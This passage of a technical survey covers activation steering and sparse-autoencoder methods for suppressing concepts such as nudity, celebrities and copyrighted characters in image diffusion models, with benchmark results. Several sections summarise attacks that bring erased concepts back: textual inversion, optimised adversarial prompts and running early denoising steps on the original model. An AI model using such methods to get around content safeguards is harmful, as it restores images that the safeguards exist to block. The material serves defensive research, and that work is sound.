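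In these tests, Wu and colleagues checked for damage to the same characters and artists they had told RASteer to protect. A real service can't list everything its users might ask for, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that concepts poorly represented in the list may still be damaged. Ordinary captions provide some evidence about unlisted content. On these, suppressing nudity with RASteer altered the images somewhat less than with CASteer.

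### Balancing demographic attributes

The same operations can balance how often a concept's variants appear, instead of removing the concept. Given the prompt "a photo of a nurse", Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a man in 0.7% of images. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) corrects such imbalances with vectors for "male" and "female", built in the same way as CASteer's.

For each image, EquiSteer chooses one of the attributes with equal probability. A gate then checks whether the prompt already specifies an attribute, since a request for a male nurse should still produce a man. For each attribute, the gate takes the highest dot product over all patches at one chosen layer in the first denoising step. It compares this value with a threshold halfway between the average for prompts that mention the attribute and the average for prompts that don't. If any attribute exceeds its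 threshold, EquiSteer generates the image without steering.

Otherwise, EquiSteer projects every attribute direction out of the activations, then adds the vector for the chosen attribute. It sets the strength to match the average score on prompts that explicitly ask for the attribute, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

Across eight professions, with 1,000 images each, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 0.403 to 0.051. Men rose to 43% of nurses, and women rose from 0.7% to 37.5% of technicians. Adding the vector alone reduced the distance only to 0.165, and clearing the old attributes first reduced it to 0.095. Without the gate, however, many prompts that asked for a man produced a woman. On these prompts the best possible distance is 0.5, which means every image follows the prompt. The distance was 0.230 without the gate and 0.495 with it.

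The method also reduced imbalances in race, age and body type, though body type improved least. Prompts with several people were harder for SANA, where the gap fell only from 0.295 to 0.155. This is probably because the gate makes one decision for the whole image, so it can't treat two people separately.

### Suppression at run time and removal from the weights

The model can still draw Snoopy when CASteer or RASteer is switched off. This is fine for a hosted service, where the operator runs the code and users only receive images. But steering offers no protection once the model is released, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the steering code.

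The unclipped rule multiplies c by the matrix I − βssᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. If all denoising steps use the same vector, a developer can also write the rule into the weights by multiplying this matrix into the last weight matrix of the cross-attention block. The model then needs no extra computation and has no separate steering code that someone could delete. Clipping can't be included because no single matrix can treat positive and negative scores differently.

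This is still a weak form of removal. With β = 2, the edit is its own inverse, so anyone who knows or can estimate s can apply it again and recover the original weights. With β = 1, the edit destroys the component along s where it is applied, but the rest of the network retains what it has learned about drawing Snoopy.

Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) extend this approach with CASE, a method described in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. CASE collects cross-attention activations for the target concept and for concepts to keep, finds the main directions in each set, and edits the model's weights to remove the target's directions while preserving the others. For three target celebrities, the average detection rate fell from 68.5% to 10.2%, while recognition of other celebrities barely changed. They did not compare CASE with CASteer.

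Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone, either. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that guide a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce it. They tested seven weight-changing methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. One of their tests, textual inversion, searches for an artificial word that makes the edited model draw the concept again.

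With ordinary prompts, UCE's images showed the erased concept 4.4% of the time, but textual inversion raised this to 71.2%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, stayed at 0.6% in both tests. But it also damaged the rest of the model. Recognition of unrelated concepts was 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. Lu and colleagues found this trade-off between robustness and side effects across the methods they tested.

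A method that did well on one test did not necessarily do well on others. STEREO, which was designed to resist adversarial prompts, held textual inversion to a 6.3% success rate. But when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model ran the rest, the concept reappeared in 21.2% of images. Lu and colleagues did not test run-time steering, but its design places it among the methods that guide a model away from a concept.

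### Adversarial prompts

CASteer works well on prompts that refer to a concept indirectly. Gaintseva and colleagues suppressed Mickey while prompting for "a mouse from Disneyland" and similar descriptions, then had people compare the results with SPM's. People judged CASteer better at removing Mickey in 84% of 185 judgements and SPM better in 2%, with the rest tied. This fits the design, since CASteer responds to what is forming in the image, whatever words the prompt uses.

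Gaintseva and colleagues do not report testing their method on prompts that an attacker has optimised against the model, which are a harder challenge than indirect wording. Results for other run-time methods are discouraging. In Moon and colleagues' experiments, AdaVD, which also uses projection in the cross-attention layers, reduced celebrity detections to zero on normal prompts, but adversarial prompts raised them to 41.6% of images. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's vectors and reweights attention, kept detections to 0.3% on the same adversarial prompts, but it also halved recognition of other celebrities.

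SAFREE did much worse when the attack searched for prompts against the protected model itself. *EraseFlow* (2025) reports that such a search succeeded 86% of the time against SAFREE. It succeeded about as often against two methods that change the weights, UCE (87%) and ESD (79%). Training against attacks made the biggest difference, and the search succeeded only 17% of the time against AdvUnlearn, which is trained this way. Combining defences also helped. The search succeeded 34% of the time against EraseFlow's own fine-tuning method alone, 25% when SAFREE was added and 1.4% when AdvUnlearn was added instead.

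The operator of a hosted service can block textual inversion by not letting users submit artificial words, and can block the test with half-finished pictures by withholding access to the denoising process. Features that accept more than text make some of these methods possible again. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that concepts which erased models suppress under simple text prompts come back with other kinds of input, and that adding a module at run time can suppress them again without retraining.

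## What changes in diffusion transformers, and does one vector serve every denoising step?

Diffusion transformers such as Flux have neither the narrow middle that h-space edits rely on nor the separate cross-attention layers that CASteer steers, so researchers had to find a new place to steer.

In *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first steered the middle layer of a transformer called U-ViT, the nearest equivalent of h-space, but this gave poor images or changes unrelated to the original photograph. They attributed this to the lack of spatial compression, since the middle of a U-ViT holds as many image tokens as its ends. Difference-of-means vectors worked best at the very start of the network, where they could add a smile or change a face's apparent gender.

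### Text and image streams

Flux.1 has 57 blocks. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which keep text and image tokens separate except in joint attention, where every token can draw on every other. The remaining 38 are single-stream blocks, which process all the tokens as one sequence. The prompt also enters through a CLIP text encoder, which condenses it into a single pooled vector. The model combines this vector with the step number and uses the result to adjust the activations in every block.

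*SHIFT* steers the pooled vector and the text tokens in the 19 double-stream blocks, but not the image tokens. The text stream has far fewer tokens than the image stream. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, another diffusion transformer, a large image takes 4,096 tokens and a prompt at most 333.

Early blocks matter most for this kind of edit. In a test using SHIFT to suppress Snoopy, steering all 19 blocks lowered the CLIP score for "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 18.7. Steering only the first seven lowered it to 21.7, and steering only the last seven lowered it to 26.2. One likely reason is that image tokens attend to the text again in every block, so an early change has more chances to affect the image.

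Edits to the image stream may need to be made at a different point in the network. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) steers image tokens from the last double-stream block onwards, because swapping activations between runs showed that this block had the most influence on the attributes under study. Li and colleagues added random noise to one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at a time. Noise in early blocks made the image unrecognisable, noise in middle blocks changed the main subject, and noise in late blocks changed only fine details. Li and colleagues therefore take a single text-stream vector from a middle block and add it in the early and middle blocks.

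### Steering a block's output instead of its update

Each block computes an update R from its incoming activation X and outputs X + R. A steering vector could change either the update or the output. If the current prompt gives X₀ and R₀, and the prompt with the desired property gives X₁ and R₁, the target output is X₁ + R₁.

Steering only the update adds the difference between the two updates:

X₀ + R₀ + (R₁ − R₀) = X₀ + R₁

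This misses the target by X₁ − X₀, the difference between the two incoming states. Steering the output adds the difference between the two outputs and leaves no error:

(X₀ + R₀) + [(X₁ + R₁) − (X₀ + R₀)] = X₁ + R₁

For example, let X₀ = (1, 0), R₀ = (1, 1), X₁ = (3, 1) and R₁ = (2, 0). The target is (5, 1). Steering the update gives (3, 0), which is off by (2, 1), and steering the output gives (5, 1).

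The result is exact only for one pair of prompts at one block. An average over many pairs reaches the target only approximately. Adding the full difference at several blocks would also overshoot, because once the first block's output is correct, the second block already receives roughly the target state. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring each block's difference with the earlier blocks' vectors already in place. SHIFT measures all the blocks on the unsteered model, scales the vectors to length 1 and sets their strength by a separate rule, so the derivation supports its choice of where to steer but does not show that the full method is exact.

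The experiments also favour steering the output over steering the result of joint attention, which is one part of the update. At strengths that suppressed Snoopy about equally, the FID between original and steered images of Pikachu was 40 for output steering and 74 for attention steering.

### A vector per token and two gates

SHIFT builds its vectors from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", run from the same starting noise. It uses 20 pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity. CASteer averages over all image patches, but SHIFT keeps a separate vector for each of the 512 text positions. This is a little surprising, because the same position holds different words in different prompts.

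In a test with attention steering, separate vectors for each denoising step lowered Snoopy's score from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single averaged vector lowered it only to 22.8. The separate vectors also changed pictures of other characters more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger edit.

To suppress a concept, SHIFT subtracts αv from each text token, where

α = γηc

The base strength γ is a fixed number. The cosine gate c compares CLIP's vector for the prompt with its vector for the concept's name. If their cosine similarity is negative, c is zero, and on Flux it can't exceed 0.15. The classifier factor η depends on the probability p, estimated by a linear classifier from the block's text activations, that the concept is still present:

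η = 1/(1 − p) − 1

This is the odds of the concept being present, capped at 20. At γ = 225 and c = 0.04, the strength is 1 when p = 0.1, 9 when p = 0.5 and 81 when p = 0.9. SHIFT then rescales each token's activation to its original length, which avoids the change in length that Sun and colleagues blamed for artefacts in h-space.

The pooled vector has its own steering vector, whose strength also depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept. Steering the pooled vector alone has a small effect, lowering Snoopy's score from 28.0 to 26.5.

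The cosine gate separates named objects well, opening fully for every Snoopy prompt but for only 1.5% of prompts about five other subjects. It also responds to prompts that don't name the target. For "Charlie Brown's dog", SHIFT lowered the Snoopy score from 24.6 to 17.0. On the 98.5% of I2P prompts that never mention nudity, detections of exposed body parts fell by about 73%. The researchers did not test prompts optimised to get past the gate.

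### Large concepts and small objects

The main experiments used two versions of Flux.1. The [schnell] version is distilled, meaning its developers trained it to produce an image in very few steps, here four. The [dev] version ran for 28 steps. The table compares NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts with those of the best competing method for each model.

| Model | Unsteered | Best competitor | SHIFT |
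|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1[schnell] | 612 | 342 (Concept Ablation) | 105 |
| Flux.1[dev], its own vectors | 605 | 173 (UCE) | 152 |
| Flux.1[dev], vectors from [schnell] | 605 | 173 (UCE) | 156 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 | not compared | 29 |

SHIFT's lead is large on [schnell] but modest on [dev]. Several competing methods were designed for older U-Net models and had no recommended settings for Flux, so the [schnell] comparison may overstate SHIFT's advantage. Image quality held up well, with FID on ordinary captions rising only from 31.6 to 31.9 on [schnell].

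The cosine gate is optional for a single concept. Without it, detections on [schnell] fell further, to 85, but image quality dropped slightly more. The gate is more useful for suppressing several concepts at once. When SHIFT targeted all seven harmful categories in I2P, the share of inappropriate images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. The vectors for these categories had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so the combined edit pushes mostly along one shared axis.

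Li and colleagues' simpler method also worked well on Flux.1, where it reduced a celebrity detector's score from 0.613 to 0.014 and a nudity score from 0.359 to 0.023. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the nudity score fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.739 to 0.220.

Small objects were much harder to remove. The next table shows how often two annotators still saw the object in SHIFT's images from [schnell], and how much the glasses images differed from the originals.

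| Strength | Glasses | Hat | Smile | FID from originals (glasses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.2% | 90.0% | 71.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 86.3% | 82.6% | 69.6% | 57 |
| 20 | 78.9% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 77 |
| 30 | 52.2% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 104 |

Even at the highest strength, about half the images still contained the object, and much else in the picture had changed. Outside the object's region, the feature similarity between original and steered images (1 means identical) fell from 0.78 at strength 10 to 0.54 at strength 30, averaged over the three tasks.

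CASteer scores every image patch, so it can edit a face without changing the wall behind it. SHIFT's gates depend only on the prompt and the text activations, and every part of the image can attend to the edited text. SHIFT is therefore better suited to keeping a concept out of new images than to editing an existing one.

### Does the direction stay valid over the denoising steps?

CASteer computes a new vector for every denoising step, whereas shifts in h-space were nearly constant, at least for common attributes. SHIFT computes its vectors at the first step and reuses them at all the others. To test this, the researchers suppressed Snoopy on [schnell] with different schedules:

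| Steps steered | Vectors | Snoopy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 28.0 |
| All four | one for all steps | 18.7 |
| All four | one for each step | 18.7 |
| First two | one for all steps | 18.8 |
| Last two | one for all steps | 26.5 |

One vector did as well as four, but the direction may still change between denoising steps. Steering the last two steps gave the same score as steering the pooled vector alone, so the text-stream edit added almost nothing at those steps, and a wrong vector there would have done no visible harm.

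Measurements show that the direction drifts across denoising steps. At the second step, its cosine with the first step's direction was still high for most blocks, though as low as 0.26 in the worst case. The cosine reached its minimum at the third or fourth step. Random directions would have a cosine near zero, so some of the original direction remains at every step.

The text stream also loses influence as the image forms. *SHIFT* cites *DifFRACT* (2026), in which some of the same researchers traced which internal features contribute to the output of [schnell]. Text-stream features accounted for 89.9% of the contribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. One vector therefore works on [schnell] mainly because the text stream contributes little at the steps where the vector would be wrong.

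A four-step run is an easy test of whether one vector can serve every step. The [dev] results are more encouraging because vectors from the first step suppressed nudity over a 28-step run, but the researchers did not report a comparison with separate vectors for each step on that model. Meral and colleagues provide better evidence from a longer, 40-step run on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The researchers started with models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding images in which the requested words were legible. They then froze each original model and fitted steering vectors to make its predictions match those of the improved version. The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, yet they recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the gain in reward on six image models. The main experiments used one set of vectors for the first half of the denoising steps and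 another for the second half, but a single set for all steps did nearly as well.

The early steps and the text stream again accounted for most of the gain. Vectors fitted only to those parts, and only to the pass that includes the prompt, recovered 89.5% of the gain in legible text and 73.7% of the gain in an automatic score of human preference.

However, the best constant vector was often far from the difference of means. Averaging the activation changes between the original and improved models recovered only 21.5% of the gain for legible text, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. For human preference, the average recovered 61.0% and the fitted vectors 90.8%. So even when a plain average fails, a constant vector may still work across steps and prompts.

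### Directions from noised examples

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* tests whether a direction learned at one noise level works at others. Its method, NA-RFM, steers models towards categories they had no label for in training. It adds a little noise to example images, runs each through the network once and records the activations at one block. This takes much less compute than recording activations while generating images of the target category, especially when the model rarely produces that category by itself.

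NA-RFM then trains a classifier on these activations and finds the directions in which small changes most affect the classifier's output. The next round of training emphasises features along these directions, and after a few rounds the method combines the leading directions into a single steering vector.

The vector works at low and intermediate noise but not at high noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, directions from low noise aligned well with those from intermediate noise but poorly with those from high noise. Under heavy noise, activations from the example images contained almost no information about the category. For the noisiest steps, NA-RFM therefore corrects the image directly, using the averages and main patterns of variation in the target images and in the full dataset.

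The paper includes a simple model of how the direction changes. Suppose two categories have averages that differ by δ and share the same spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ. If the ratio of noise to signal is σ, the direction that best separates them is proportional to

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ δ

Noise doesn't turn this vector if the spread is equal in every direction. Otherwise, the vector turns gradually as noise increases. With δ = (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 4, it lies at 14° to the first axis without noise, 22° at σ = 1 and 38° at σ = 3. The difference of means would not turn in this model, because noise shrinks δ without rotating it. The drift that SHIFT measured in Flux must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as the way the network transforms its input.

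The timing results look like the reverse of SHIFT's. Without the high-noise correction, steering CIFAR-10 images throughout the run produced the target category 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Steering only during the late half of the steps produced it 90.2% of the time, and steering only during the early half produced it 24.2% of the time.

The two results are compatible. NA-RFM's vector comes from lightly noised images, so it matches the late steps and fits the early ones poorly. The U-Net it steers also has no text stream whose influence could fade. A fixed vector works only at steps where it matches the activations and the edited part of the network still affects the image. Those steps come early in Flux's text stream and late in this U-Net.

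Other work also suggests that the best time to steer depends on the task. Hu and colleagues got the best edits by steering the first 30 to 50 of 100 steps. Steering only the first 10 was too weak, and steering all 100 failed to preserve the original photograph. They used a different vector at each step, so their results don't show whether one vector is enough. For artistic style, *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) concentrates a learned edit in the late denoising steps of a U-Net, where texture and appearance are easiest to change.

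The NA-RFM results also suggest that choices made for older models may not carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-10, steering the U-Net's bottleneck gave 47.4% accuracy, compared with 97.9% at the block just before it, although the method did use the bottleneck for faces. For one dog breed, the difference of means reached only 6.2%, compared with 30.5% for the learned direction.

The method has also worked on a transformer, SiT-XL/2, which has 28 blocks. Adding the steering vectors to the high-noise correction raised average accuracy over four categories from 12.9% to 61.3%. However, the researchers chose the blocks and strengths separately for each category, and the FID was still high, at 152. The result is evidence that such directions exist in a transformer, but it does not yet provide a general way to use them.

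### Transfer between distilled and full models

SHIFT's vectors from [schnell] worked almost as well on [dev] as [dev]'s own, leaving 156 detections instead of 152. The two models' nudity directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 across the 19 blocks, compared with 0.25 for the direction of a different concept. Distillation therefore changed the directions somewhat but preserved enough of them for steering.

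Transfer was less reliable for style. Without steering, a vision-language model recognised Van Gogh's style in 68% of [dev]'s images. Steering reduced this to 10% with [dev]'s own vectors and 20% with transferred ones. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, the model still recognised the style in 32% of images with either set of vectors.

Transferring vectors saves little computing time, because SHIFT builds them from only the first denoising step, which takes about 0.6 seconds per prompt on either model. Transfer is mainly useful because a developer could reuse existing vectors after switching between versions of a model.

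### Steering the prompt's vectors instead

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) edit the prompt's token vectors before they enter the diffusion model, so they don't need to search for a layer. The edited prompt applies at every denoising step. They want to discover the variety a model can produce for a word such as "dog" without naming the attributes in advance.

They generate 10,000 images from one prompt and repeatedly pick two of them. They add noise to the first, have the model predict the clean image, and measure the squared distance between that prediction and the second image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, then shows how to change the vector for "dog" to reduce this distance. After collecting 10,000 such gradients, they extract common directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. To steer, they add a multiple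 of one direction d to the token's vector e:

e' = e + λd

They collect the gradients at the noisiest step, where the prompt affected the prediction most. This agrees with evidence from Flux that text matters most early in denoising.

In SDXL, a U-Net model, the directions changed images about three times as much as random directions of the same length, measured by perceptual distance across five concepts. The researchers also found directions for car styles, dog breeds and poses in Flux.1[schnell], but showed only example images as evidence.

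ELROND's directions can also transfer from a full model to a distilled one. Distilled models tend to produce similar-looking images, and random combinations of directions restored some of the lost variety. For dogs, the FID between images from a distilled SDXL and the full model fell from 50.3 to 25.1 with the distilled model's own directions, and to 24.1 with the full model's.

Finding the directions requires backpropagation through the whole diffusion model, so ELROND takes far more compute than averaging activations. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so at high strengths, editing the word for one subject can change another subject too.

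## Are sparse-autoencoder features good controls for image generators?

CASteer and SHIFT build new steering vectors for every concept they suppress. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from a model's activations in a single training run, and researchers then pick the few that correspond to a concept. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used this approach to suppress objects and art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

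### Learning and scoring the features

SAeUron works on the output of a single cross-attention block. To choose it, Cywiński and Deja switched off the blocks one at a time and looked at how the images changed. One block mattered most for objects and another for style, so they trained a separate autoencoder on each. Both blocks output a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 1,280 numbers per patch. The training data came from 81,600 prompts and all 50 denoising steps, and each patch was a separate example.

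For a patch with activation x, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The list z has 20,480 entries, one per feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec holds one feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so x̂ is a weighted sum of at most 32 directions plus the constant b. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x, and an extra term in the loss revives features that have stopped activating. The trained object autoencoder left about 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

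This training uses no labels, so someone still has to find out which features stand for bears. Cywiński and Deja score each feature i by comparing prompts with and without the concept:

score_i = μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

Here μ_i is the feature's average activation at a given denoising step, and dividing by the sum over all features turns it into a share of the total. Suppose an autoencoder has only three features:

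| Feature | Average with bears | Share | Average without bears | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Only feature A is specific to bears. Feature B is the most active feature in pictures of bears, but it is just as active in other pictures. In the real autoencoders, nearly all scores were close to zero, and SAeUron needed only one feature per style and an average of 1.9 per object.

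### Pushing a feature below zero

During generation, SAeUron encodes every patch and checks the selected features. Wherever one of them exceeds its average over a set of validation prompts, SAeUron changes its activation to

z_i' = γ μ_i(with) z_i

where the multiplier γ is negative. It then decodes the edited list and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The net effect on the patch is to add (z_i' − z_i) times the feature's direction, which is steering with a gate and a strength that depends on the patch.

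Cywiński and Deja used γ = −1 for every style, but objects needed separate tuning, with values from −1 to −30. Suppose feature A has an activation of 5 on a patch of bear fur. With γ = −5 the new value is −5 × 0.4 × 5 = −10, and with γ = −30 it is −60. Setting the activation to zero would be enough to remove the feature, and a reflection like CASteer's would give −5. A strong multiplier therefore pushes the activation far below zero, to values that TopK features rarely or never take in normal use.

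### Features that people can inspect

The method's main appeal is that a developer can inspect a feature before using it. Cywiński and Deja overlaid heatmaps of feature activations on the images. The features for butterflies were active on the butterfly regardless of style, and the features for a brick-like style were active on the patterned background but not on the object in front of it. They also showed such heatmaps to GPT-4o, which described one feature as responding to the faces and eyes of rabbits. Developers have no comparable description of the parts of a difference-of-means vector.

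The selected features also carry most of the information about what is in the picture. A simple classifier that used only those one or two features per object recognised objects with high accuracy at most denoising steps, even on the pass without the prompt, where the text could not reveal the object.

The main test of suppression was UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. It uses image classifiers to compute three scores. The first is the share of images prompted with the target concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it. The other two measure how well the generator can still produce other concepts of the same kind and concepts of the other kind (styles, for example, when the target is an object). SAeUron averaged 97.9% over the three scores for styles, the best of ten methods. For objects it averaged 83.7%, behind SalUn, which fine-tunes selected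 weights and averaged 94.3%.

In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) attributed the weaker object results to feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several features. They continued training an existing autoencoder with labels from the prompts, training one chosen feature per concept to activate whenever that concept was present. This raised the object average to 91.5%, compared with 82.3% for SAeUron in their own run. With one feature per concept, they also had to try only 7 multipliers during tuning, instead of 210 combinations of multipliers and features.

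### SDXL Turbo and text embeddings

Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled model that can produce an image in one step. According to *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026), each U-Net block has its own autoencoder, which learns from the update that the block makes. The autoencoders revealed interpretable features that people could use to edit images, but deleting objects was difficult.

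When each block has its own autoencoder, a feature found in one block has no counterpart in the next. Lei and Yao trained a single autoencoder for four blocks and all 50 steps of the full SDXL model. It explained about 60% of the variance in the updates, compared with 51% for the SDXL Turbo autoencoders in their one-step setting. They also used it to trace concepts through the network, and found that activity related to a concept moves from an early block to later ones as denoising proceeds. But the features selected for a concept were less stable. When only the random seed changed, about seven of the ten stayed the same, compared with eight or nine for the SDXL Turbo autoencoders.

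Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained their autoencoder on the text encoder instead. To steer, they encode a short description C of the concept, such as a list of words for nudity, and add the decoded result to the prompt's embedding x:

x' = x + W_dec(λ z_C)

A negative λ removes the concept and a positive one adds it. Once C and λ are fixed, the added term is the same for every prompt, so it is an ordinary steering vector, with the autoencoder filtering the concept's embedding. The same autoencoder can work with any image generator that shares the text encoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram also applied the method to SDXL Turbo and Flux.

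In Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 0.4%. They had trained the autoencoder on those same prompts, so four sets of adversarial prompts provide a harder test. On these, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. MACE, which edits the weights, lowered the rate further, to 1.7%, but its images matched ordinary captions less well, with a CLIP score of 28.7 compared with 30.8 for their method.

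### Steered activations outside the normal range

If an attempt to remove a bear ruins the whole image, a classifier can count the removal as successful because it detects no bear. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined how steering with features changes both the activations and the images in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. They tested four pipelines: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo autoencoders, and G-SAE, a method from language models that also uses labels to tie features to concepts.

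For each object in UnlearnCanvas, they generated images with and without suppression and compared the activations at the steered layer. The table's first two result columns show what share of the steered activations fell outside the distribution of normal activations at the median multiplier. The last column shows how often a vision-language model found artefacts, such as large blobs that break with the style, nearly blank images or ghostly outlines.

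| Pipeline | Values outside normal range | Lengths outside normal range | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

Without steering, the artefact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo. Activation lengths normally cluster around 100 but reached 1,000 with steering.

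The automated judge, a vision-language model, probably understated the damage. On a subset of 150 images, most of the 18 human annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while the model found them in only 39.5%. However, unusual activations are only loosely connected to artefacts. G-SAE produced the fewest artefacts, although almost all of its activations had abnormal lengths.

Weaker steering does not solve the problem. When Cassano and colleagues tried to suppress horses, weak multipliers left the horse in the image and strong ones ruined the image. One likely reason is that these pipelines steer only one block, so they have to steer it much harder to get the same result. CASteer had almost no effect when applied to any single layer.

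### Replacing patches instead of steering them

The features still locate the object well, so Cassano and colleagues used them only to find it. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks every patch where a selected feature exceeds its average, and its neighboring patches. It then overwrites each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch in the same image, at the same layer and step, so it needs no multiplier.

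Marking the neighbouring patches is important because information about the object spreads beyond its outline. When they were left unmarked, removal with SAeUron's features fell from 85.4% to 49.1%. This spread may also explain why random patches worked better than the nearest unmarked ones, which could still contain traces of the object.

The next table compares steering with replacement on UnlearnCanvas, with the steering result first in each cell. The last column shows how often a classifier still recognised the requested style.

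| Features from | Images with artefacts | Object removed | Style kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% → 16.3% | 87.2% → 85.4% | 74.1% → 86.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% → 15.5% | 94.7% → 91.4% | 88.5% → 98.0% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% → 22.5% | 78.1% → 94.0% | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| SDXL Turbo | 61.0% → 8.0% | 13.9% → 14.4% | not measured |

Replacement greatly reduced artefacts in all four pipelines, with little or no loss in removal. The SDXL Turbo result is a weak success, though, because the object remained recognisable in about 86% of images under either method.

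Annotators also preferred replacement. They chose a winner in 927 of 1,183 comparisons between SAEmnesia's steering and replacement with the same features, and replacement won 95.5% of these. In 231 of the other 256 comparisons, they rated both images as bad.

Some objects hardly benefited. With SAeUron's features, the rate of artefacts fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. For humans it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the features detect each object, so the autoencoder's mistakes carry over to replacement.

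It also worked less well on realistic pictures. For nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacement with a single SAEmnesia feature reduced detections of exposed body parts from 47 to 27 and the rate of artefacts from 98% to 39.7%. With SAEuron's features, detections rose from 18 to 21.

Cassano and colleagues argue that replacement keeps activations in-distribution because every activation comes from the model itself. That holds for each patch alone, but the combination of patches can still be unusual, such as a piece of sky in the middle of a meadow. The remaining artefacts suggest that these unusual combinations cause some trouble, though far less than extreme values do.

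### Adversarial prompts

Replacement did not make suppression more robust. The next table shows removal before and after UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises five extra tokens at the start of the prompt.

| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 84.6% | 28.3% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.1% | 56.2% |

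With SAEmnesia's features, replacement lost fewer points under attack than steering did, but only because it started lower. Steering still scored higher after the attack in both pipelines.

Cywiński and Deja dispute that such figures show the object coming back. An attack counts as successful whenever the classifier's top guess is the target, and if SAeUron removes a bear without replacing it, that guess is largely random. After successful attacks, the CLIP similarity between the image and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. A ruined picture can therefore count as a removal, and a picture without the object can count as a successful attack. Their argument is plausible for SAeUron's steering, but they did not test replacement.

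### Can better features close the gap?

One response is to train features that correspond more closely to concepts. This helps researchers choose the right feature, but the objection in *Look But Don't Touch* mainly concerns what happens when they steer with it. SAEmnesia already had one feature per concept, and its rate of artefacts was only seven points lower than SAeUron's. To reduce artefacts in the example images for the original SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues used a multiplier of −1 and steered only the last 25 steps.

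*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that related concepts share features. Its method, SAEParate, adds a contrastive loss to the autoencoder's training that pulls together the feature patterns of images with the same concept and pushes apart those of images with different concepts. The loss gives more weight to patches that attend to the concept's words in the prompt, which reduces the influence of the background.

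SAEParate helped most when the target for removal was a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, and the model still had to generate dogs in other styles and other cartoons. It averaged 94.5% on this task, compared with 56.9% for SAeUron and 65.7% for the best earlier method. It was still vulnerable to attack, and UnlearnDiffAtk reduced its removal of objects from 94.9% to 49.7%.

SAEParate may also reduce artefacts, because it used small multipliers, between −0.1 and −1, for 18 of the 20 objects. This evidence is indirect, since the size of the edit also depends on how strongly the new features activate. Combinations still needed stronger multipliers, as large as −11. The reported FID of 64.0, close to SAeUron's 62.2, does not show whether artefacts decreased, because it measures the images that should stay the same, not those from which the target was removed. Kim and colleagues describe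 patch replacement as a solution to a separate problem.

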